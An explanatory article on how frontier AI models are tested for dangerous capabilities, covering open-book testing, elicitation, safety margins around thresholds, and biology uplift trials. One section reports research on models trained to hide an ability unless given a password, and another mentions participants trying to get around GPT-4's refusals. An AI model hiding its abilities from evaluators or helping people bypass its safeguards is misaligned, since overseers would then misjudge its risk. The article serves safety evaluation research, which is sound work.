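# Open-book testing of frontier AI models and the safety margins added to capability thresholds

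## Open-book tests, elicitation and safety margins: the basic ideas

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, its developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. In a closed-book test, the model has only the question and what it learned in training. In an open-book test, it may also use supplied documents, a search engine or worked examples, and it can score quite differently. Users have the internet and months to experiment, so they may get more out of the model than either test did. Many developers therefore plan to act before a test result reaches the level they consider dangerous, leaving a gap called a safety margin.

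### Why developers test, and what follows

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. A company writes down in advance its capability thresholds, the levels of ability that would make a model too risky without extra protection. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts work out how an attack might unfold, and the company builds tests around their scenarios. Some tests only compare the new model with an older one that the company already judged safe. Others probe a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. The most elaborate tests have novices carry out much of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without.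 The difference in success between the two groups is the model's uplift.

When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add safeguards or, under some policies, assess the risk again with safeguards in place. Reaching the threshold does not by itself stop a release. Safeguards can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft or restrict what users can do with the model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic plans to maintain filters against dangerous requests on models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. It also plans to control who gets exemptions from the filters and to pay people who find ways around them.

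A threshold described in words still needs a link to a test result. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends turning each threshold into a score. A company that cannot do this could instead set an alert threshold, a lower score at which it will reassess the model. Setting the alert threshold too low delays harmless models and burdens legitimate users, while setting it too high lets a dangerous model through. The Frontier Model Forum considers missing a dangerous model the worse mistake, and sees this as a reason to test more models than strictly necessary.

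### What a model may use during a test

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared a language model answering from memory to a student taking a closed-book exam, and a system that searches a document collection to a student taking an open-book exam. They trained a model called T5 to answer questions without documents. On a set of quiz questions, their best version scored 51.9%, against 57.9% for the best system that searched documents. On a harder task, where rival systems received an article containing the answer, T5 fell further behind, scoring 36.2% against 51.9%. These were different systems, so the gaps do not measure how much access to documents would improve any one model.

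*NanoKnow* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, using a family of small models called nanochat. Every version answered more questions correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from the model's own training text. Evidently, models don't always recall facts they saw in training. Larger models remembered more and gained relatively less from the passages. All of them did better still with passages tailored to the questions, which *NanoKnow* compares to an answer booklet, while ordinary web passages are more like a textbook. A tester who supplies a laboratory manual has to know whether it is closer to an answer booklet or a textbook.

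A closed-book ranking can also be a poor guide to which model is stronger with tools. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models one set of questions to answer from memory and another to answer with a search tool. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from memory (51.5% to 30.6%) but lower with search (64.6% to 73.2%). Because the two sets of questions differ, the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helped it.

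Search engines and manuals are only some of the possible aids:

- Retrieval is an automatic search of a document collection that places the passages it finds in the prompt. It supplies facts the model never learned or cannot recall, provided the search finds the right passage.
- Web access widens the collection to most of what is public, including material newer than the model's training, and lets the model follow one search with another.
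- A long document placed whole in the prompt removes the search step. The model still has to find the relevant part and apply it.
- Demonstrations are worked examples of the task. They show the method and the expected form of the answer.
- A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. With one, a model can try a procedure out and correct its mistakes as well as describe it.
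- More computing time allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

Developers often supply several aids at once. On the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, code execution and a large allowance of working text. The combined aids produced the gain of about eight points, and the two scores don't show how much of it came from searching.

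Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes choosing and tuning these aids, and training the model further. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for testing, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would reach by tricking or retraining the model.

### Why failure gives only a lower bound

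A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model didn't complete the task under those particular conditions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. In their main example, from cybersecurity, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in the original test, and 71% in a single attempt once other researchers had built a better scaffold.

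Open-book conditions make the problem worse because language models can pick up a skill from material in the prompt (in-context learning). A model may manage some steps of a dangerous task and lack others, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can hardly predict whether a document or a few examples would supply the missing ones. Scoring can also hide ability. When Roberts and colleagues reread 150 answers that their automatic scorer had marked wrong, they found 40 acceptable. Of these, 20 worded a listed answer differently and 20 were missing from the answer list.

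For misuse, however, a developer needs to know only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. If testers are better than every relevant attacker at finding dangerous abilities, their failure to find any is evidence of safety, and privileged access to unrestricted versions and further training can give them that advantage. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testers have it, and note that it disappears once attackers get the weights. The Frontier Model Forum takes a more practical approach and would match testing effort to what realistic adversaries could manage. On either view, finding no dangerous ability is stronger evidence of safety the harder testers tried, so a model that fails with a manual, tools and several attempts offers more reassurance than one that fails closed-book. But the Forum estimates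 that a typical bottleneck assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, while users can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

A success shows ability only if the model did not simply look up the answer. A model with web access may find the test's questions or solutions online, which is called search-time contamination. Its score is then little evidence of how it would do on tasks whose solutions nobody has posted. In the Mythos Preview runs, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases of copying as wrong. Closed-book tests have a similar weakness when test questions have leaked into the training data. Finding general instructions online and applying them should count toward the result, because an attacker could do that too, though the uplift over the internet alone may be small.

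Testers can also err by being too generous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, allows testers to correct failures that look like easily fixable glitches. It warns that testers will overestimate a model if they excuse a real limitation as a glitch, and underestimate it if they miss a glitch that could be fixed.

### What a safety margin has to cover

A safety margin may have to cover capability gains between tests, because developers test at intervals while training continues and new versions appear. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. Barnett and Thiergart object that such a buffer works only if weaker, measurable abilities appear well before the dangerous ones. If both appear together, or closer together than expected, a model can cross the threshold between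 two tests.

Weak elicitation is a separate problem, in which the model could already do more on the day of the test than the tester got it to do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives an example: on a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had earlier got 0.51. Better testing would reduce the part of the margin that covers this problem.

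Even careful testers need to allow for capability gains that users make after release, because some of the techniques do not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving "buffer room" for these gains, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited period. How long the allowance must last depends on whether the developer can still respond after release. A company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten safeguards later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

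A simple sum shows how these demands compete for the same space. Let *s* be the test score and *T* the capability threshold. Let *g* be the growth expected before the next test, *e* the shortfall in elicitation and *u* the later gains by users. The margin holds as long as

*s* + *g* + *e* + *u* < *T*,

so the alert threshold should be no higher than *T* − (*g* + *e* + *u*). A developer who sizes the margin for growth alone has in effect set *e* and *u* to zero. Plain addition is a simplification. One better scaffold might close the tester's shortfall and also account for most of the users' gain, or two aids might achieve more together than separately.

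The sum is in test points, the most direct unit, but a margin can also be expressed in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a developer might promise a new test before effective compute has grown fourfold. Converting between compute and months requires a growth rate. Anthropic uses a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute to illustrate a normal pace of progress, and an 81-fold increase for double that pace. At the normal pace, a fourfold margin lasts 12 × ln 4 / ln 9 months, or about seven and a half. At double the pace, it lasts less than four. When progress speeds up, a fixed testing interval therefore allows more growth between tests, whereas a fixed compute margin requires more frequent tests. Neither unit translates directly into what users will achieve with better prompts and tools. To project later performance,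 METR has measured how much its own elicitation work raised scores, and it describes the resulting estimates as very approximate.

A safety margin can also be a rule of judgement without a number. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A rule of judgement lets the company weigh evidence that no single score captures, but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company kept any margin.

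### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has a 100-question test of laboratory skill, with the capability threshold at 70% and the alert threshold at 50%. A new model scores 40% closed-book and 55% with a manual in the prompt.

| | Closed-book | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 40% | 55% |
| Position relative to the alert threshold (50%) | 10 points below | 5 points above |
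| Decision | Release with ordinary safeguards | Closer assessment or stronger safeguards first |
| Distance to the capability threshold (70%) | 30 points | 15 points |

Both columns describe the same model. A developer who ran only the closed-book test would think the model was 30 points below the capability threshold. Any user with the manual halves that gap on the day of release, and a further gain of 15 points brings the model to the threshold without setting off an alert. A developer who ran the open-book test would know that only 15 points remained and would already have started a closer assessment.

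The margin between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is 20 points. Another model that scored 49% with the manual would pass without an alert, and it could gain 20 points and still be below the capability threshold, at 69%. But if growth before the next test added 8 points, better elicitation 6 and users' later discoveries 10, the model would gain 24 points and reach 73%. To prevent this, the developer would have needed an alert threshold of 46% or lower. If the developer had planned only for growth, a 20-point margin would have seemed more than twice as large as necessary.

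Random variation in scores also uses up some of the margin. On 100 questions, a score of 55% has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 points, so the 95% range is roughly 45% to 65%. A model whose true level is 55% would score below 50% in about 13% of runs and fail to trigger the alert. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 3 points on either side.

The example also assumes that 70% is the right threshold for both tests. Whether it is depends on where the figure came from. Suppose 70% is the average score of specialists working from memory, and the same specialists reach 85% with the manual. If the developer wants to detect specialist-level skill, the open-book threshold should be 85%. The alert, still 20 points lower, moves to 65%, and a model scoring 55% no longer triggers it. But if 70% is the share of steps a person must get right for the procedure to work,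 the manual does not change the threshold, and the alert stays at 50%.

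## Manuals and worked examples placed in the prompt

To measure how much a model can learn from a document in its prompt, researchers need material that was not in its training data, because otherwise the model may have memorized the answers. Researchers have used a barely documented language, fictional manuals and invented rules. In some experiments the document made no difference, and in others it raised the score more than tenfold.

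### A language learned from one book

Kalamang is a language with almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues used it for a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates sentences between Kalamang and English with reference material in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long prompts, describes this material as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues took their results as a sign that models could learn to translate from the book.

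Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the book's grammatical explanations accounted for the original results. The 500-page book also contains more than 1,000 example sentences with translations, and the original experiments did not separate the two. They therefore split the book and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model whose prompt could hold the whole text. They pooled the benchmark's two sets of 50 test sentences and scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how many character sequences and words a translation shares with a reference version, on a scale where a perfect match scores 100.

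| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
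| The same without the explanations | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

Putting the whole book in the prompt roughly tripled the score, and most of that gain remained when the explanations were removed and only the examples were left. The examples alone scored slightly higher than the full text for translation into English. They scored 3.6 points lower for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 once Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss under each sentence.

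With the explanations alone, a model scored twice as high as with no material. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond the words they contained. Grammar helped a little more in a different task, where Gemini had to label the meaning and function of each part of a Kalamang word. It got 40.1% right with the whole book, 45.4% with the examples, and 46.1% with the examples and a list of the language's grammatical features from a linguistic database.

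Aycock and colleagues did not conclude that models cannot learn from books in general, and their main evidence comes from one 2024 model. Newer models may make better use of explanations. For a capability test, the dispute affects which document to supply more than it affects the basic finding. Under either reading, a model that could hardly translate a sentence became much better at it within a single prompt. But a tester who supplied only the explanatory chapters would have recorded a score of 22.6 for translation into Kalamang and missed about half of the ability that the fullest set of materials brought out.

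The benchmark also compares the models with a human learner who was not fluent in Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues consider this baseline somewhat flawed, because the person may have kept learning from the test sentences. When Google's Gemini team later used the benchmark, it asked the same person to rate both the model's translations and their own, which could have biased the ratings. The test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, which is too few to show how much a model and a person differ in learning from the same book.

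Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani, two languages that were in Gemini's training data. Adding a grammar book barely changed the score for translation into Nepali (42.5 without, 42.6 with) and lowered the score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. A document therefore helps most with subjects the model learned least about in training, and an irrelevant or badly organised one can make performance worse. The open-book score is not always higher than the closed-book score, so a tester trying to measure a model's full ability needs both.

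### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

Early language models had room for only a handful of worked examples. GPT-3's prompt held 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while GPT-4o's held up to 128,000. This growth let researchers put hundreds or thousands of worked examples in a single prompt, a technique called many-shot in-context learning (*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, 2025).

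Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of prompts with many worked examples in 2024. They found substantial improvements on various tasks when they went from a few examples to hundreds, according to *AdapShot* (2026), a paper on making such prompts more efficient. They also tried variants that needed fewer examples annotated by people. Bertsch and colleagues found that as they added examples, scores kept rising, especially on tasks with many possible answers, and the order of the examples mattered less.

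Later results were less uniform. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports tests on prediction tasks using tables of data, with the number of demonstrations rising from 8 to 512. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. Its o3-mini gained about 1.8%, but did worse with 512 demonstrations than with 64. A model given extra training in learning from examples gained more than 15% over the same range. The value of adding demonstrations thus depends on the model as well as the task, and testers cannot assume that the longest prompt will give the highest score.

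The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In the Kalamang experiments, Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Kalamang with all of the book's sentence pairs in the prompt. When Aycock and colleagues instead retrieved five similar sentence pairs for each word of the sentence to be translated, it scored 38.9, which was also higher than its score with the whole grammar book, and the prompt was about one twentieth as long. A study by Zou and colleagues, cited in *AdapShot*, suggests a possible reason. Models handled 64,000 tokens of examples when they only had to find a similar one, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all the examples together.

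### New rules and procedures from long documents

A half-right translation still earns points, but following an unfamiliar procedure can demand much more. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 500 documents or document collections and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts invented some of the content (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or drew on obscure and very recent sources, spending about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. In a typical task, the model must troubleshoot a product from its manual or decide a case under the invented law.

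A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents. When given them, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models did worst on tasks that required them to work out a law from experimental data or reason within a simulated environment. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of these. Longer inputs lowered every model's score, and more reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

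Scores rose little in the following months. In July 2026, Tencent published scores of 24.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for its own Hy3, according to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tencent also helped create the benchmark.

These scores are low partly because an answer must satisfy every criterion, and tasks average 16.6 criteria each. In one example from Dou and colleagues, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demands a command that does not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the software manual and rightly rejected the command, but its alternative left out the compulsory request for airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer failed because it met only two of the four criteria.

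Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined such failures more closely. In their runs, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and in three quarters of these it got the facts right but missed a local rule, such as a required label, format or order of steps. For a misuse test, the relevant success rate lies somewhere between the two figures, because a missing label would seldom stop an attacker but a missing step could ruin the procedure. A tester using this kind of marking would need experts to say which criteria are essential.

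In the same experiments, twelve established techniques for searching the document, reorganising it or checking the answer gained less than one point over putting everything in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the document's requirements before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. A generic round of criticism with the same amount of computing did not produce a similar gain. The models could already identify most of the requirements, and a tester who put the manual in the prompt and asked the question once would have underestimated what they could do with it.

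Stronger models do far better when the document contains one new rule instead of a whole system. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 110 computer tasks and 50 simulated robot tasks, each with an arbitrary rule that an agent could not work out from common sense. For example, an agent might have to rewrite a notification in a particular letter case or stack objects in a particular order. Agents received the rule as text, as a video of a person following it, or not at all.

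Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82% of its computer runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 76%. The other four models solved between 15% and 36%, depending on the model and on whether the rule came as text or video. On a subset of 37 computer tasks, Liu and colleagues measured what the rule itself contributed:

| Model | No rule | Rule as text | Rule as video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
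| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% |

The three models look about equally incapable without a rule in the prompt, but with one, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is about three times that of the others or more. A closed-book test would not have shown this difference.

Models that succeeded under one rule could fail under another. Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for each task, and GPT-6 Astra completed only 38% of the computer tasks under all three. Robot tasks were much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 27% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 26%. These failures rarely came from misunderstanding the rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about the robot rules correctly before it began to act, but completed only 20% of the corresponding tasks.

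### Demonstrations used for further training

A tester can also train the model on demonstrations instead of placing them in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew the ability was there, so they could check which methods recovered it. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, in which the tester scores the model's own attempts, often worked too but was less reliable. Testers can use it when they have no good answers to demonstrate, as long as they can recognise one.

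These models had been trained to hide their abilities, and natural failures may respond differently. The result is still a reason to distrust a low score from prompting alone when testers could train the model on a few good solutions. Training may not work as well for new knowledge. When Aycock and colleagues trained Gemini on the Kalamang book's sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower in translation than when it had the same sentences in its prompt. But after about an hour of training on those sentences, a small specialist translation model nearly matched Gemini with the whole book in its prompt when translating into Kalamang. Demonstrations in the prompt are also useful, particularly for a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, such as the GPT-4 base model, for which METR used a few-shot prompt.

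### Choosing documents for a test

GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the computer tasks rose by 62 points once it had a written rule. Few safety margins could cover a gap that large between a developer's test and a user's first attempt. The case is extreme because Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to be impossible without the rule. Much of the general science behind a dangerous task is probably in a model's training data already, and the Nepali result suggests that a document adds little to what a model knows well. Barnett and Thiergart raised a more worrying case, in which a document supplies a missing step. The model's closed-book score could then be close to zero even if it knew nearly everything else.

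Testers cannot rule this out by trying every combination of documents, since ten texts can be combined in 1,023 ways even before reordering or trimming. They also cannot include everything, because long prompts lowered scores on CL-bench and the full list of Kalamang sentences did worse than a few relevant ones. They could ask experts which step the model is missing, choose a few documents likely to supply it, and report the score with each. If one document raises the score sharply, testing a second of the same kind would show whether the result depended on a lucky choice.

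Manuals and worked examples also must not give away the answer, because the test measures copying if an example matches the question too closely. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the four weaker models completed 85% of a set of 13 tasks when the test repeated exactly what a video had shown, but only 46% when the task used new items under the same rule.

Good manuals for dangerous tasks may be hard to obtain. Key details may be secret or scattered, and an outsider may be unable to tell good instructions from bad ones. Worked examples, which improved Kalamang translation the most, are likely to be rarer than textbooks. Someone who has reliable instructions may also gain little from the model, because the instructions already supply most of what they lacked. If a model scores 15% closed-book and 60% with a manual, much of the 45-point gain comes from the manual. To measure the uplift from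 the model itself, testers would have to compare people who have only the manual with people who have both the manual and the model, much as biology trials give both groups internet access.

This reply is strongest for a skilled person who has complete instructions. A novice may have the right document but be unable to follow it, and models explain documents well. GPT-6 Astra's difficulty with robot arms would matter little in that case, because the novice would do the physical work. For an attack carried out on a computer, the model may not need a capable human partner, since the best agents could both read a rule and act on it.

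The document also does not have to describe the dangerous task itself. When Liu and colleagues moved their computer tasks to applications with a different layout and design, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together averaged 74%, compared with 75% before. This is only weak evidence that a model could adapt a harmless manual to a harmful purpose, because a new screen layout is a much smaller change than a new laboratory procedure. Testers can check that possibility with documents anyone can download, and the argument from scarcity is also weakest for those documents. But people who can get a manual that only a government laboratory holds probably have expert help already, and a developer learns little from testing with such a manual about what the model adds for everyone else.

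## Biology trials in which the control group has the internet

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with the internet alone (the control group) or with the internet and a model. The test is therefore open-book for both groups. The model provides uplift only if the people using it write better plans than the control group, however dangerous their plans look.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a model's usefulness should be compared with that of the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. The internet can be a strong alternative. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that the company found more dangerous material online than it had expected, including step-by-step methods.

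### Which internet the control group gets

Search engines now show AI-written answers with their results, and some web pages are written by AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that control participants may get help from AI in this way. If this help improves their work, the measured uplift shrinks even though the model is no weaker.

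Developers can avoid this by choosing an earlier baseline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic chose the tools available in 2023. Read literally, that baseline includes GPT-4, but the control group in Anthropic's trial had only "basic internet resources".

The choice of baseline year matters because gains accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes novices 1.3 times as successful as the model before it. If the control group always has the previous model, the measured uplift will be 1.3 for each of five successive releases. With a baseline fixed before the first release, the measured uplift for the fifth will be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A developer that keeps updating its baseline could release all five models without seeing a large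 effect.

A fixed baseline has a different drawback. The benefit measured against it includes help that people can already get from other companies' models, so it doesn't show how much risk a developer would prevent by holding a new model back. A 20-participant trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, because its comparison group used Kimi K3, a rival model, instead of the internet alone. A small difference between the groups in such a trial would mean that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 offers, but both models could still be far more useful than the internet.

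Researchers cannot give participants the internet as it was in 2021, so they block or forbid AI tools instead. OpenAI told its control group that anyone using generative AI would be disqualified. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

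### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's study of GPT-4 had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. In sessions of up to five hours, they answered five written tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. Among those given GPT-4, the biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

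Experts graded the answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. After OpenAI corrected for comparing many outcomes at once, no difference was statistically significant. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome assessed. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also pointed out that the usual significance tests are designed to limit false alarms, whereas in safety testing a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm.

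Participants could use the internet, but GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools in this study and could use online material only if they copied it into the prompt. Some people with access to GPT-4 never used it. Both conditions probably made the uplift smaller than it could have been. Other trials of the period also found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of such trials, lists one from 2024 with 15 teams and another in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts. Neither found a significant uplift.

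In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The model group used Claude without safeguards and with extended reasoning and a research tool, so this time the model could search too. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% (±13) and the Opus 4 group 63% (±13), which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. A group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), or 1.70 times. All participants made critical errors.

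Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. It considered Opus 4's 2.53 times too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached its capability threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards. The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, well within the reported range, the same plans would have shown an uplift of almost 2.9 times. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant the difference between the two scores.

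The trial also shows how quickly a margin can disappear. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 times under the updated grading scheme. The increase from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 was nearly four times the gap that remained between Opus 4 and 2.8. Part of that increase came from moving to a larger type of model, since Sonnet 4 gained much less.

### A trial in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory and found no evidence of uplift. Everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic funded a larger study with other members of the Frontier Model Forum.

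Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran that study from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together model common procedures in virology. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone took four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

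Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). On a cell culture task, however, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the model group than in the control group.

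So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with slight harm or a substantial benefit, but probably not with a fivefold effect.

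Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. After learning the actual result and seeing one another's forecasts, they agreed more closely about the risk. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", but does not conclude that there was no effect.

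### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Uplift also appears in work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The table compares this result with those of the other 2025 models.

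| Trial and task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: written plan, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*: computer-based biology tasks | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues: cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The first row gives average marks and the others give success rates, which explains part of the contrast. A plan earns marks for every good section, even if an error elsewhere would make the whole plan fail. In Anthropic's trial, the average mark more than doubled although every participant still made critical errors. Participants get no such partial credit for a laboratory procedure. Language models also write long, detailed answers, and OpenAI suspected that this was partly why its participants' answers looked more complete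 with GPT-4.

Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a correct movement or a healthy culture looks like. Many practitioners interviewed for *STREAM* considered paper exercises highly dubious stand-ins for a real threat. Anthropic accepts that paper exercises are much weaker evidence than laboratory work, but used a similar threshold for its planning trial to be cautious.

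Tacit knowledge does not explain the whole result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before starting bench work on one task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a workable combination in their final attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded.

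The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Wrong advice had stopped some participants before their hands-on skill mattered. If all 60 people who reached this stage had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly double the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Correct advice would also have removed only one of the obstacles, since 17 people with a workable choice still failed.

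*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had argued for studying failures in this way, by recording the number and type of mistakes at each step, because participants vary too much for a single significance test to settle whether a model helps. The random assignment in Hong and colleagues' trial makes the comparison fair, and the records of mistakes show what a newer model would have to do better.

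### The participants' skill as elicitation

In an uplift trial, the participants decide how to prompt and use the model, whereas testers choose the prompts and tools when they give a model a set of questions. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that it measured a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it. In Hong and colleagues' model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

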